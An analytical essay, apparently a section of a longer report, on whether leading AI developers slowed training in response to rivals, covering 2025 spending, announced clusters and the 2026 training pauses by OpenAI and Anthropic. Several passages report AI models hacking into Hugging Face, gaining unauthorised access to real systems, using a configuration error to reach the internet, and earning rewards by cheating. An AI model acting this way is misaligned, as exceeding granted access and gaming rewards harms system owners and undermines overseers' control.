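The biggest buyers of chips did not cut their orders, which they should have done if cheap training had made large clusters pointless. Microsoft kept to the $80 billion it had planned for the year to June 2025. Meta had announced spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025 on 24 January, three days before the crash, and in April it raised the range to $64 billion to $72 billion. In early February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced $75 billion for the year, up from about $53 billion in 2024, and Amazon announced about $100 billion, up from $83 billion.

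The news about DeepSeek did not lead the companies to hold back, but it may not have caused the increases either. They had been expanding for two years and must have settled most of these plans before R1 appeared. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors on 29 January that it was too early to say what DeepSeek meant for spending.

Developers saw DeepSeek's small declared training run together with its test results, and a small run that produces a strong model is a sign of an efficient rival. They were therefore not reassured, although a simple reading of the assurance game suggests they should have been, because a small run can mean that a rival is holding back. DeepSeek also hadn't chosen a small run out of caution. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

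### Clusters announced in public

On 2 September 2024 Elon Musk announced that xAI had brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, into service in Memphis. He said the company had built it in 122 days and would double it within months. Eight weeks later Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its next models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, which he said was bigger than any he had seen reported for others.

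Zuckerberg was plainly keeping track of rivals' figures, but Meta had planned to own enough chips for such a cluster long before Musk's announcement. In January 2024, Zuckerberg said it would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. Meta also hardly changed its forecast for 2024 investment, which went from $37–40 billion in July to $38–40 billion at the end of October. If it had rushed to match Colossus, it would probably have raised the forecast more, although it could have moved chips from other uses without spending more.

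AI developers' boasts about compute later grew faster than their clusters. In July 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would have well over a million AI chips in service by the end of the year, and joked that his team should work out how to get a hundred times as many. Two days later Musk announced a goal of computing power equal to 50 million H100s within five years. Neither man tied his number to a particular training run, so rivals learned more about the two developers' ambitions than about how fast they were moving.

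OpenAI came closer to a useful disclosure when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said the model came from its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips. But rivals can't calculate the compute from the number of chips without knowing how long the run lasted. The disclosure also came with the finished model, too late for rivals to respond during the run.

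There is no sign that any leading developer cut back its compute buildout because a rival had announced a larger one. In 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a rival's cluster, and so benefited from it without having to match it.

### Two pauses in one month

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Anthropic argued against one developer pausing alone, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused some of their work without an agreement between them.

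OpenAI was the first to disclose a pause. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI did not cite any rival's behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but that smaller runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

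Anthropic followed on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Most of that training had since resumed. Anthropic told Axios that it needed time to install live monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which models practise, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

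The dates make it unlikely that either company was responding to the other's pause. OpenAI's two-week pause had ended by 18 August, so it began no later than 4 August, almost four weeks before Anthropic said anything in public. If "several weeks" means at least three, Anthropic's pause had begun by about 10 August, before OpenAI announced its own. Each company might have heard privately what the other was doing, but each also had sufficient reason of its own to pause.

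One disclosure did lead a rival to act, but it concerned a security failure rather than a compute figure or a decision to pause. Anthropic says that OpenAI's account of its July incident prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found three incidents of its own. Those findings contributed to Anthropic's pause, though it might have paused anyway, because the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident with an Anthropic model on 4 August.

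Observers could easily have mistaken the two pauses for a joint one. On 19 August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race in which everyone has to slow down behind a safety car, but noted that the developers had no formal agreement. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and released Astra six days later. It was already speeding up again by the time Anthropic announced its pause.

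The August pauses would have been hard to see in a published compute total. Two weeks is less than 4 per cent of a year, so even a complete halt might not show in an annual figure, and this one was partial. Safety work also uses compute, so a more careful company could report a higher total. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it monitored. Figures for future capacity would have been just as misleading. In the newsletter where it reported its slowdown, OpenAI also announced that it had joined a data-centre project in Ohio of about 8 gigawatts, four times the capacity it used at the end of 2025.

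### A restart that took three weeks to announce

OpenAI announced a wider pause around 25 September. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not say so until 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

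For 22 of the 28 days between those two announcements, OpenAI was training again while its latest public statement was that it had stopped. A rival that had halted in response would have spent three weeks waiting for a competitor that had already resumed. This can't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's first model, because a developer that stops never restarts. The dates below suggest that such news often came late in 2026.

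| What changed | When | When the developer announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | April, for about a month | 31 August |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | By 4 August, for two weeks | 18 August |
| Anthropic paused riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | 31 August |
| OpenAI restarted its largest run | 28 August | 1 September |
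| OpenAI ended its wider pause | 1 October | 23 October |

Frequent reports on compute use could have helped most in October, when daily figures for OpenAI's largest runs would have given rivals a good chance of noticing the restart within days. The April freeze would have been much harder to detect, because Anthropic stopped changing the training tasks rather than stopping training itself. It removed more than a tenth of the tasks until it had fixed faults such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

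Rivals kept releasing products during and after OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic released one model on 28 September and another on 7 October, and Google announced a workplace agent on 8 October, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT on 7 October. The outlet said that this did not look like a pause. However, developers finish most of a model's training well before its release, so the launches are weak evidence of whether anyone had slowed the training of the next one.

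### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's decision in November is a better test, because no incident forced it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that the company put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company now required stronger safeguards before training a model of that generation, and that it would wait longer if its security was not good enough by January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller research continued, which he admitted would make up for some of the delay.

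Anthropic disclosed the delay on 30 November, before the run had started, so rivals had several weeks in which they could have delayed their own runs. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement within hours, but it proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence. Those limits would apply in the future and did not delay OpenAI's work in December. The speed of the reply also suggests that they had been working on it before they read Amodei's essay.

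A few days earlier, OpenAI had published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and suggested using the measure to pace AI development, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model predicts each token about as well as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. Rivals would learn more about capability from perplexity than from a compute figure, as they would from other test results. But developers would have to test their models on the same text, and perplexity misses most of what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

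### Whether anyone slowed because a rival had

By early December no leading developer had said that it slowed its training because another had. The antitrust risk that Holland & Knight describe weakens this as evidence that none did, since a company that followed a rival would be wise to give another reason. Anthropic described its August measures as decisions within one company, and Amodei called its November steps "voluntary and unilateral". Both descriptions may be accurate, but a company's lawyers would prefer them either way because of the antitrust risk.

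The pauses also had several possible causes in common. OpenAI and Anthropic had suffered similar security failures within weeks of each other. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the pauses to the employees' statement on pacing, which had just come out. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the White House was planning to vet powerful models before release. Any of these could have made both developers more careful at once, even if neither knew what the other was doing.

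Separating these causes would require comparing two similar developers that had no accidents of their own, one that could see its rivals had paused and one that could not. No such comparison exists. The evidence covers two companies and a handful of decisions over a few months, and nearly all of those decisions are known only from the companies' own accounts.

Developers have copied one another's safety commitments more readily than their pauses. When Amodei promised in September to admit outside evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei explains such imitation as a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay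 near the front for this to work well, which pushes its rivals to race as well as to copy. Admitting an evaluator also sets a developer back much less than delaying a flagship model by six weeks, so a rival's agreement to the first is weak evidence that it would agree to the second.

Chinese developers might slow down after an American pause without choosing to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the American leaders, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the leaders' models and methods. If American developers held back each new model for another six months, Chinese ones would lose about six months of new models to learn from. This is a forecast of something nobody has observed yet. If it is right, a Chinese slowdown after an American one would look like deliberate restraint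 in response, even though the cause was a shortage of new models to learn from.
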